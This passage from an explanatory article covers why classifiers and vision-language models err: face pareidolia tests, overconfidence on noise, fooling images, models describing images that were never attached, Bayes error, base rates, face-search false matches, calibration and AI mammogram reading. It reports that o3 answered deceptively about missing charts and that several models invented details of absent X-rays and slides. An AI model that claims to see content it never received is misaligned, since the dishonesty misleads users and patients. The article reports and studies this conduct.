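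Ordinary detectors rarely responded to the crops. RetinaFace found a face in about 1% of them. Hamilton and colleagues' 7.9% is a different measure that also counts detections made at very low confidence, so the two figures don't conflict. A second detector reported a person in about 9% of the crops, but in a smaller sample it reported one just as often in pieces of background, so the faces were not the reason.

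Of the 3,408 faces that did not look human to the annotator, LLaVA-1.5 classified 56% as human, Qwen2-VL 51%, and the larger of two CLIP models 45%. The smaller CLIP model classified 15% as human, and SmolVLM, another vision-language model, 5%. The sixth model, a vision transformer that took no text and compared each crop with the annotator's examples, also classified 5% as human.

On these figures LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL look alike. To find out whether the answers came from the face, the researchers took 400 of the crops and made three controls for each from the same photograph. The first was a piece of background with no face in it. The second was the same crop cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, which keeps the colours and textures but breaks up the face. The third was a plain patch in the crop's average colour. An answer that depends on the face should become rare on all three. The table shows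 how often each model answered "human":

| Model | Real human faces | Illusory faces | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 93% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP, smaller | 71% | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| CLIP, larger | not tested | 44% | 51% | 87% | 87% |

LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" less often as the face disappeared, so it did respond to the faces. SmolVLM did too, and it came closest to people in distinguishing illusory faces from real ones. Qwen2-VL answered "human" for every plain patch, as it did for every photograph of a real person. When the researchers asked it to describe 20 plain patches in its own words, it mentioned a person every time, typically standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same answers with no image, so its 51% for illusory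 faces is not evidence of pareidolia.

The CLIP models went wrong for another reason. CLIP compares an image with a short text for each category and picks the closest match, however poor. The text for the last category was "none of the above", which describes nothing an image could resemble, so CLIP assigned shuffled crops to the closest kind of face. Chen and colleagues then wrote four texts for each category, using phrases such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face" for the last one. With these texts, the smaller CLIP model classified 22% of the shuffled crops as human, down from 86%, and none of the plain patches.

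The wording of the question changed the other models' answers too. When it listed only the category names, without explaining that they were kinds of face, LLaVA-1.5 called 11% of the illusory faces human and Qwen2-VL 9%, and Qwen2-VL no longer called any plain patch human. When it mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 96% of the illusory faces and for every plain patch. The broader category could explain the 96%, but not the answers for the plain patches, which contain no pattern. Rieth and colleagues' students also saw more in the noise because they had been told to expect it, but they still answered "no" to about two thirds of the pictures.

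The evidence that these models mistake animal and cartoon faces for human ones is weaker than the results with the controls, because it depends on a single annotator's judgment. Another person might well have seen a human face where the annotator saw an alien. The plain patches avoid this problem, because nobody would see a person in a uniform square of beige.

Chen and colleagues tested only small models, none of them recent, and ran everything on a laptop. Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM have about 2 billion parameters, and LLaVA-1.5 has 7 billion. Tests of newer models are scarce. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (November 2026) makes the claim in its title about recent transformers that learn from images without labels, as DINOv2 does. These transformers don't answer in words, so the paper does not show whether a large commercial model would see a person in a plain patch.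 Chen and colleagues' test needs only a model's answers, so anyone with access to GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 could run it on those models.

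## Why do machines describe things that are not in the image?

A machine can describe something that is not in an image for two reasons. A classifier with a fixed list of categories has to pick from the list, even when the image is television static. A vision-language model can infer a likely answer from the wording of a question without using the image. Qwen2-VL apparently did this when it described a person in a patch of plain colour.

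### Confidence about noise

A sensible response to static would give every category about the same probability, such as 10% each for ten categories. The softmax function allows this, but only if the scores are nearly equal. Because it depends on the differences between scores, larger scores in the same proportions produce a more confident answer. In the earlier example, scores of 2 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for cat gave "dog" a probability of 0.67. Multiplying all three scores by five gives

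$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + e^{5} + e^{0}} = \frac{22{,}026}{22{,}026 + 148 + 1} \approx 0.993$$

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network produces such large scores when its input is far enough from the training data. The proof covers ReLU networks, in which the non-linear step replaces every negative sum with zero. Suppose someone multiplies all the values in an image by a number $\alpha$ and keeps raising it. At first, units inside the network switch between zero and non-zero, but beyond some value of $\alpha$ none of them switches again. From then on the network is a plain weighted sum, and the score for category $i$ is $\alpha s_i + c_i$, where $s_i$ and $c_i$ no longer change. If $k$ is the category with the largest $s$, its probability is

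$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq k} e^{-\alpha (s_k - s_i) - (c_k - c_i)}}$$

Every $s_k - s_i$ is positive, so each term in the sum shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability approaches 1. This happens for almost every starting image. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that $\alpha$ must be larger before the probability gets close to 1. Rejecting low-confidence answers does not help either, because these answers have high confidence.

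Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until a network trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 assigned one category 99.9% confidence, which took a median scaling factor of 8.1. When they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

They also tried two remedies. In the first, half the pictures in each training step were noise, and the program penalised the network for favouring any category on them. In the second, the program first altered each noise picture to make the network as confident as possible, then applied the same penalty. The table shows the average probability that the network gave its top category.

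| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test photographs from the ten categories | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other kinds of object | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Neither remedy made the network worse at classifying ordinary photographs, but neither lowered its confidence on photographs of other objects, which a classifier is much more likely to be given in use than static.

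Another approach is to give the network an extra category for everything else. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an extra category of a particular form keeps the network's confidence from rising without limit, because far from the training data that category scores higher than the original ones. This guarantee also covers only very distant inputs, but a photograph of an unfamiliar animal may be close to the training data in every respect except the animal.

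### Fooling images and DeepDream

Researchers had been deliberately getting confident wrong answers from networks for some years before this proof. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated pictures by a method modelled on evolution. Their program changed a picture at random, showed it to a network, and kept it if the network gave it a higher score in any category than it had given any earlier picture. The researchers had hoped to get recognisable objects, but they got patterns that people could not recognise, some of which the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

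The results depended on the network and on how the program drew the pictures. A network that read handwritten digits identified static as digits with 99.99% confidence within 50 rounds of breeding. AlexNet, which sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet categories, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds its median confidence was 21.6%, though pictures for 45 categories reached at least 99%. When the program drew with regular shapes and repeated patterns instead, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds.

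Many of the regular patterns contained fragments of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated fragments usually lowered the network's confidence slightly, so extra copies raised it, even where a real object would have only one. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the confidence to how a classifier divides up all possible pictures. Every picture falls into some category's region, and these regions are far larger than the part of them that real photographs occupy. A picture can therefore lie deep inside the "baseball" region without resembling any baseball photograph.

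Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding a category for fooling images. When they retrained AlexNet with 9,000 such images, its median confidence in newly bred ones fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. With the digit network, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 other pictures from the same kind of drawing program into the new category, although people had bred those pictures to look like real things. It seems to have learned the style of the drawing program, so these results give little evidence of how it would treat other kinds of nonsense.

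In *Inceptionism* (June 2015), Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka used a similar method to see what a network had learned. They started with random noise and gradually changed it to raise the score for a chosen category. This worked only when they also required neighbouring pixels to be similar, as they are in photographs. The pictures for "dumbbell" included muscular arms, probably because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. The arm was a shortcut of the kind described earlier.

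The engineers then let the program strengthen whatever a layer already detected in a photograph. If a cloud slightly resembled a bird, the program changed the pixels to make it more like a bird, the network responded more strongly, and after many rounds a detailed bird appeared. A network trained mostly on animals filled the sky with animals, while horizons in other pictures turned into towers. Google released the program that summer as DeepDream. Its pictures show which patterns a network responds to, but they are not examples of a network misreading a photograph, because the program had altered the photograph.

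### Questions about missing images

A vision-language model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a short list, so it can write that no image is attached, but often it does not. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 subjects, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Answers that expressed any uncertainty or mentioned the missing image did not count as confident descriptions.

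With no image attached, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, complete with its number, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide that was also missing, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with matching anatomical details. Models did this more often when instructed to base their statements on the visual evidence, and most then described the missing image 90% to 100% of the time. Chat applications detected the missing image more often than the same companies' models did when software called them directly. But adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" made the descriptions return, and a program might well send such a line after an upload has failed.

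Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a skin mole and a tissue slide, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common single results, but diseases outnumbered them in total. The diseases included heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers, which need urgent action. This test used only one model, and the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached. In the main test, GPT-5 made the opposite mistake and reported a non-existent chest X-ray as normal, which could be just as dangerous for a sick patient.

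### How a model can answer without looking

These descriptions can also lead to correct answers. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six established benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

These percentages include lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the images would keep 71% of its accuracy (50/70) by guessing at random. The raw scores are clearer. On a set of five-option microscopy questions, where random guessing earns 20%, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 43.8% without them. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, it got 47.9% right without images, although the test's makers had tried to remove questions that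 text-only models could answer.

Some of this is ordinary reasoning. A question may describe a patient's age and symptoms, and a doctor could also name the most likely disease from those details. Other questions may have leaked into the models' training data, since the benchmarks are public. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about that test.

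Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The model could not process images. On questions it had not seen, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have used patterns in the wording and the answer options. If the correct option tended to be the most detailed one, for example, a model could learn that from 100,000 examples, while a radiologist looking at the X-ray would have no reason to. The test is therefore a poor measure of who reads X-rays better, and the result does not show that a language model could replace a radiologist, who has to interpret X-rays without four answers to choose from.

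Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 answered questions with missing images less accurately when a note told it that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the note in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. They suggest that the note makes the model reason cautiously from the facts in the question. Without it, they think, the model assumes an image exists and answers in its usual way, which also uses patterns it learned from similar questions. Neither the model nor a human reader could easily list these patterns.

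This is a hypothesis, and they tested only one model. The note also asked the model to write down its reasons and made the prompt less like ordinary benchmark questions, either of which might have lowered the score. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would help separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, the result matters to test designers, who often ask a model to guess without the image and discard the questions it gets right. This method will miss some questions that a model can answer without the image.

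### What training rewards

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the penalty used in training. The penalty depends on the probability of the correct answer, so using the image helps only as far as it improves that probability. Averaged over many examples, the most that the image can reduce the penalty is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

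Here $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer $A$, first when the model has only the question $Q$ and then when it also has the image $V$. Suppose the image always determines the answer. If the answer to a type of question is "yes" half the time, ignoring the image adds an average penalty of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the answer is "yes" 95% of the time, ignoring the image adds only $-0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln 0.05$, or about 0.20, so training pushes the model much less strongly to use the image.

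Ordinary training also contains no examples with a missing or unrelated image, so nothing in it rewards a model for declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap with the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \text{no image}) \approx \sum_v p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)$$

When a model is asked about a missing image, it may average the answers $a$ it would give to each possible image $v$, weighted by how likely that image is to accompany the question $q$ in the training data. This would explain why its answers skew towards serious disease, since people publish photographs of moles mostly because something is wrong with them. If 60% of the mole photographs in the training data showed melanoma, the model would answer "melanoma" to about 60% of questions about missing mole photographs, even though very few moles are cancerous.

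Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that two processes are at work. In one, the model answers straight from the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that does not exist and answers from that. They examined the internal activity of two open models answering questions with the image present, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify answers that closely matched what the model had written without the image. Probes given the activity from a single answer were right 57% to 75% of the time, and probes that compared matched pairs were right 71% to 97% of the time.

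If the proposal is right, removing giveaway wording from training questions would address only the first process. But the evidence for the proposal is indirect. A model can give the same answer with and without the image because it ignored the image, or because its guess happened to be right and the image confirmed it. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave testing cause and effect to later work.

### How far this resembles pareidolia

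Expectation affects people too. When researchers told students to look for faces, the students reported seeing them in random blobs. A question about "the fracture in this X-ray" has a similar effect on a machine, and in both cases the reported content comes from past experience.

Fooling images are closer to pareidolia in the ordinary sense, because the fragments are really in the picture. Nguyen and colleagues remark that people who know a picture's label can often see why the network chose it. This was the researchers' own impression, though, and later experiments on whether people can guess such labels gave conflicting results.

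The likeness ends when there is no image, because a person needs at least a few suitable marks to see a face. The models described images when they had received none, whereas a person would presumably ask where the picture was. People also usually know that the face in the socket is an illusion, but the models' answers showed no sign of doubt.

People and models also make these errors for different reasons. A person who is too quick to see faces may benefit, because missing a real one could be harmful. If Ahmed and colleagues are right, the models' similar bias towards serious disease comes from which pictures people collect, not from weighing the harm of a missed cancer against that of a false alarm.

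### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a separate program that withholds an answer when the image does not fit the question. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) built one on CLIP that compares the text with parts of the image at successive layers. They tested it on 19,004 examples with related, unrelated and blank images. Without it, 14 vision-language models gave unsupported answers at rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. The detector alone cut this to 7.5%. It sorted 83.5% of the inputs into the correct group, though confusing a blank image with an unrelated one does no harm.

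Removing questions that models can answer without the image gives a better idea of what they can see, though it does not change the models. Asadi and colleagues ran three models without images on three benchmarks and removed every question that any model got right, which left 23% to 26% of the questions in each. With the images restored, the models scored much lower on the remaining questions than on the full benchmarks, and their ranking changed on two of the three. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

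That fall exaggerates the problem. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions, so the filter discards many sound questions because of lucky guesses. It also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

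Developers can also train a model to admit that an image is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes removing important content from requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it was missing. When asked about charts that were not provided, GPT-5's reasoning version answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier o3. Yet GPT-5 was one of the models that later described missing images in the study by Asadi and colleagues. The two tests used different questions, settings and scoring rules, so their results do not contradict each other, but a model that does well with missing charts evidently will not always do well with missing X-rays.

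Ahmed and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2026, trained ten open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters in two stages. The first taught each model to match a question with its own image rather than with others. The second presented each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind, and an image from an unrelated field. The model had to answer the first and decline the others. Over 15 training runs, the rate of unsupported answers fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. These are the averages for four runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

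| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers, blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unsupported answers, image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Unsupported answers, wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Wrongful refusals, right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The drawback, shown in the last row, is wrongful refusals, which ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. In one run of another model they reached 44%, and its accuracy on the right images fell from 53% to 36%. Simply instructing Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline when unsure gave 38% wrongful refusals. A detector placed in front of the untrained model matched the trained model on unsupported answers, with slightly fewer wrongful refusals. But the trained model answered more questions correctly when the image was right (45% against 38%), because a detector can only discard answers,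 not improve them.

When Ahmed and colleagues trained the model only on questions with the right image, unsupported answers rose from 45% to 96%. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about a valid image left the rate at 77%. Adding blank images to the training fixed the problem only for blank images. The model apparently learns to decline only in the situations it was trained on. The full training made no difference on a separate test of errors about images that are present.

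Even before this training, larger versions of the same model gave fewer unsupported answers (28% at 72 billion parameters), so the commercial models of late 2026 may do better still. The hardest case will probably remain the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Two people who checked 140 such examples by hand disagreed on 46.

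## What limits the accuracy of any classifier, human or machine?

Better training can reduce the errors that come from relying on the wrong cue or answering without looking. Even the best possible classifier would still make errors where the evidence is ambiguous. A small shadow on a chest X-ray may be a scar or an early tumour, and if both can produce exactly the same shadow, nobody can tell which it is from that image alone.

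### Overlapping evidence

Suppose a test gives each scan a single number. Healthy people average 0 and patients average 2. Within each group the numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of people fall within 1 of their group's average. The test's d′, which measures how well it separates the two groups, is therefore 2.

The curves for patients and healthy people overlap. At a reading of $x$, the patients' curve is $e^{2x-2}$ times as high as the healthy one. At 1.5 this ratio is $e^1$, or about 2.7, so if the two groups are equally large, 73% of people with that reading are patients. The best answer for that reading is "ill", and it is wrong 27% of the time. At a reading of exactly 1, the curves are equally high, so either answer is wrong half the time.

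With equal groups, the best threshold is 1, where the curves cross. It misses the 16% of patients who score below 1 and raises a false alarm for the 16% of healthy people who score above it, so the overall error rate is about 16%. This is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve with the evidence available. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give it as

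$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x)\}\big]$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the probability that a case with evidence $x$ is positive, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases. For each case, the best classifier gives the more likely answer, so its chance of being wrong is the probability of the other answer.

This example has an exact answer because its curves are invented. Researchers rarely know the real curves, as *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) points out, so they estimate the limit. One method asks many people to label each picture. If 45 out of 50 people call a picture an animal, the estimated chance of error for that picture is 10%, and the average over all the pictures is the estimated limit. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) used this method and suggested that vision transformers may already have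 reached the limit on standard benchmarks.

Estimating the limit from disagreement among human labelers gave an impossible result when researchers sorted the CIFAR-10 test photographs into animals and everything else. The estimated limit was higher than the error rate of a vision transformer, which got only 5 of the 10,000 pictures wrong. Ushio and colleagues explain that the original labels were in effect assigned before the photographs were reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, while the 50 or so people who later labeled each picture saw only the small version and were less sure. But the transformer also worked from the small pictures, so they must have contained information that people could not use. Disagreement among people therefore shows how ambiguous an image is to them, and may overstate the lowest error rate a classifier could reach.

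Identical twins are harder to tell apart. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, reports that about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins. When programs search 12 million police photographs, some photographs of the wrong person score as high as those of the right one. Grother attributes this to twins and siblings, and to records that list one person under two identities. He says people may do better than software on twins if the pictures are good enough. If so, some of the overlap in scores comes from the software's measurements rather than the photographs.

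### Choosing a threshold when cases are rare

The best threshold changes if only 1% of the people tested are ill. A rule that makes the fewest errors should raise an alarm only where patients outnumber healthy people with the same reading:

$$0.01 \times e^{2x-2} > 0.99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x > 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 99 \approx 3.3$$

The rule with the fewest errors flags only scores above 3.3. About 10% of patients score that high, so the rule misses about nine patients in ten. It is wrong about 0.95% of the time, hardly better than calling everyone healthy, which is wrong 1% of the time.

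This happens because counting errors treats a missed illness as no worse than a needless follow-up appointment. If a miss is $C$ times as bad as a false alarm, the left side of the inequality should be multiplied by $C$, which lowers the threshold. The table shows the results for 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill.

| A miss is | Best threshold | Patients found (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) |
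|---|---|---|---|
| as bad as a false alarm | 3.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 times as bad | 2.1 | 44 | 158 |
| 99 times as bad | 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 |

The evidence is the same in all three rows, and statistics cannot determine which row is best without a decision about how bad each kind of error is. Grother makes the same point in slides about face recognition, where the system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy". A claim that a system uses the "optimal" threshold therefore means little unless it comes with the weight given to each kind of error.

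### Base rates

The base rate is how common the thing looked for is among everything examined. It also determines the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. Take a hypothetical screening programme in which 6 women in every 1,000 have breast cancer. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%, which correspond to a d′ of about 3. These are the results for 10,000 women:

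| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 48 | 149 |
| **No alarm** | 12 | 9,791 |

Only 48 of the 197 alarms are correct, or about one in four. The test is wrong about just 1.5% of healthy women, but there are 166 healthy women for every woman with cancer. With base rate $b$, the general formula is

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times b}{\text{sensitivity} \times b + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - b)}$$

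If half the women had cancer, as they might in a deliberately balanced test set, 98% of the same test's alarms would be correct. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, only 24% are correct. Finding every cancer would raise that share to 29%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 39%. When a condition is rare, the share of correct alarms therefore depends more on specificity than on sensitivity.

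Real screening gives similar figures. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study of 41,469 exams from the Dutch screening programme. Pairs of radiologists called back 23.9 women per 1,000 and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, so about 28% of their alarms were correct. The alarms are still useful. In the hypothetical programme, an alarm raises a woman's chance of having cancer from 0.6% to 24%, which justifies a second look but not a diagnosis.

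### Chance matches in large searches

A face search is a screening test in which almost nobody is a true case. The program compares one photograph with a gallery of stored faces and reports every face that scores above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above that threshold. Apple gives a rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which is reassuring for unlocking a phone because the phone compares a stranger with only one owner. In a search of 10 million faces, the same rate produces about ten false matches. If the person sought is also in the gallery and matches, the right person is one of about eleven candidates.

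NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the probability of at least one false match in a gallery of $N$ faces as

$$1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

With a false match rate of one in a million, this gives:

| Faces in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

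The formula assumes that the program makes a separate comparison with every stored face. Most programs do, but NIST notes that a significant minority work differently, and that some adjust their scores so that a larger gallery does not produce more false matches.

The owner can also raise the threshold. To get one false match per hundred searches of 10 million faces, the false match rate would have to be one in a billion, and a threshold that strict rejects more of the true matches. How many more depends on how well the program separates people. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people. When leading programs searched the gallery with pictures of him in sunglasses or with his head turned 60 degrees, they ranked the portrait first, with a high score.

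Other methods get worse quickly as the gallery grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula that forecasts this decline from small tests. It forecasts that a method that correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100, and 80% in a group of 1,000, would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. Across 476 sets of results, forecasts for groups ten times larger than those tested were typically off by about 5 percentage points. A high score on a small gallery is therefore poor evidence of how well a method would search a whole country's photographs.

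### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the scans to which it gives a 70% chance of cancer, 70% should show cancer. The softmax function produces numbers that look like probabilities, but it doesn't ensure that they are calibrated.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared confidence with accuracy on 2,000 questions about photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 99.9% but answered only 55.6% correctly. Every answer had a confidence of at least 90%, so a rule that accepted only answers at or above that level would have accepted all the wrong ones. This may be partly because the researchers calculated confidence from very short answers, and the probability of a single word can be close to 1 even when the answer is unreliable.

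Good calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that gives every woman a 0.6% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't help identify which women have it. Ushio and colleagues make this point about any classifier that always reports the base rate. A useful score also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5.

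*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) shows that a confidence signal can have a small calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. When Qwen2-VL-2B stated its confidence in words, it gave nearly the same figure every time, and the AUC on clear images was 0.49. A confidence signal taken from inside the model had an AUC of 0.92 on the same answers. Both signals had small, almost identical calibration errors because the model was usually right and always confident.

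Training can hide a weak link between a model's confidence and how it reached its answer. According to *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), a training method designed for vision-language models lowered their calibration error without strengthening that link. Their confidence was least closely tied to what they had taken from the image.

### When conditions change

Calibration holds only for the kind of cases on which someone measured it, so distribution shift can undo it, even if only the base rate changes. Suppose developers train and calibrate a classifier on scans of which half show cancer. A score of 90% is then nine times as common among scans that show cancer as among scans that don't. If the same classifier is used in a population where 1% have cancer, and the scans of sick and healthy people look the same as before, the odds of cancer at that score are 9 × 1 to 99, or 1 to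 11. The chance of cancer is therefore about 8%, not 90%.

A classifier's accuracy can also change with the people it is used on. Grother reports the false match rates of one face recognition program for men aged 20 to 35. Its threshold was meant to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. The actual rate for two men born in the same country ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the country. Someone who checked the threshold on the group with the lowest rate and then used it on the group with the highest would get about 15 times as many false matches as expected.

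Poor pictures can also cause false matches. Grother shows a blurred face image, only 32 by 24 pixels, that scored highly against the wrong person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in 1,000 in controlled settings such as passport checks. It describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure.

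### Declining to answer

A classifier can reduce its errors by abstaining, which means passing uncertain cases to someone else. In the example with the two bell curves and equal groups, suppose the classifier answers only when the reading is below 0.5 or above 1.5. It passes on 24% of cases, and its error rate on the rest falls from 16% to 9%. The cases it passes on are the hardest, and anyone who judged them from the same reading would get 38% of them wrong. Abstaining therefore helps only if the next reader has other evidence or can extract more information from the image.

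The Dutch study tested this with mammograms. For each exam, the software gave a probability of cancer and a separate measure of its own certainty, because such networks tend to be overconfident. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the women's exams and tested them on the other half. The software decided 38% of the exams alone, and two radiologists read the rest. The number of women called back was almost the same as when two radiologists read every exam (23.6 per 1,000 instead of 23.9), and so was the number of cancers found (6.6 per 1,000 instead of 6.7).

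The certainty measure separated easier exams from harder ones. The AUC, the probability that an exam with cancer scores higher than one without, was 0.96 when the software was certain and 0.87 when it was not. The researchers applied the method to exams from 2003 to 2018, not to current patients. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the software would save less time on their exams. The software also classified one breast as normal with certainty when it had an early cancer that screening had found, although the first of the two radiologists had made the same mistake.

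### More data or more evidence

More training data helps a classifier find the best rule for the evidence it has. With too few examples, a developer might set the threshold in the bell-curve example at 1.5 instead of 1, giving an error rate of 19%. More examples would bring the error rate down towards 16%, but never below it. Extra data also helps with distribution shift if it comes from the hospital or camera the system will work with.

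Lowering the error rate below 16% requires evidence that separates the two groups better. Suppose the doctor takes a second image from another angle, with the same averages and spread. If the random variation in the two images is unrelated, averaging the readings cuts the spread to 0.71 and raises d′ to 2.83, and the error rate falls to 8%. If the variation has a correlation of 0.5, the error rate falls only to 12%. Using a copy of the first image leaves the error rate at 16%.

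A patient's history can do the same job. A shadow that has not changed in five years is probably a scar, but a single X-ray cannot show that. This is how a person can beat a more accurate reader of the image. Suppose software reads the scan with a d′ of 2.5, for an error rate of 11%, while a doctor manages a d′ of 2 and an error rate of 16%. The doctor also knows the patient's history, which has a d′ of 2 by itself and is unrelated to the random variation in the scan. Independent sources combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

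$$d'_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.83$$

The doctor's error rate is then 8%, lower than the software's. If the doctor combined the history with the software's reading instead of their own, they would have a d′ of 3.2 and an error rate of about 5%. The advantage would disappear if the software had the history too.

Statistical models often beat experts on average, as *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) notes, but a person with information the model lacks can make the combination better than either alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that a person who combined the evidence perfectly could never do worse with the software's help, but would gain less the more its information overlapped with their own. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026)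 finds that real people often miss this gain, but that a person can be sure of benefiting when the software tends to be right where the person is wrong.

Grother considers software far better than people at comparing photographs of strangers' faces, but says that people may do better with someone they know well, whom they have seen from many angles over many years. Facts from outside the photograph can help even more. If a search of 10 million faces returns ten innocent people, a detective may be able to rule out most of them by learning that they live far away or were at work at the time of the crime, which no comparison of faces could reveal.

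## What happens when software reads medical scans in place of doctors?

European breast cancer screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, even though the great majority show no cancer. Radiologists are in short supply, so hospitals have a reason to hand some of the reading to software. A large randomised trial found that screening worked at least as well when software did part of the job and one radiologist still looked at every exam. In September 2026 a German company announced European certification for software that reports some mammograms as normal without a radiologist looking at them, but there is much less evidence for this use.

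The programs concerned give each exam a score or a category. They work differently from the vision-language models that diagnosed X-rays nobody had attached.

### The MASAI trial

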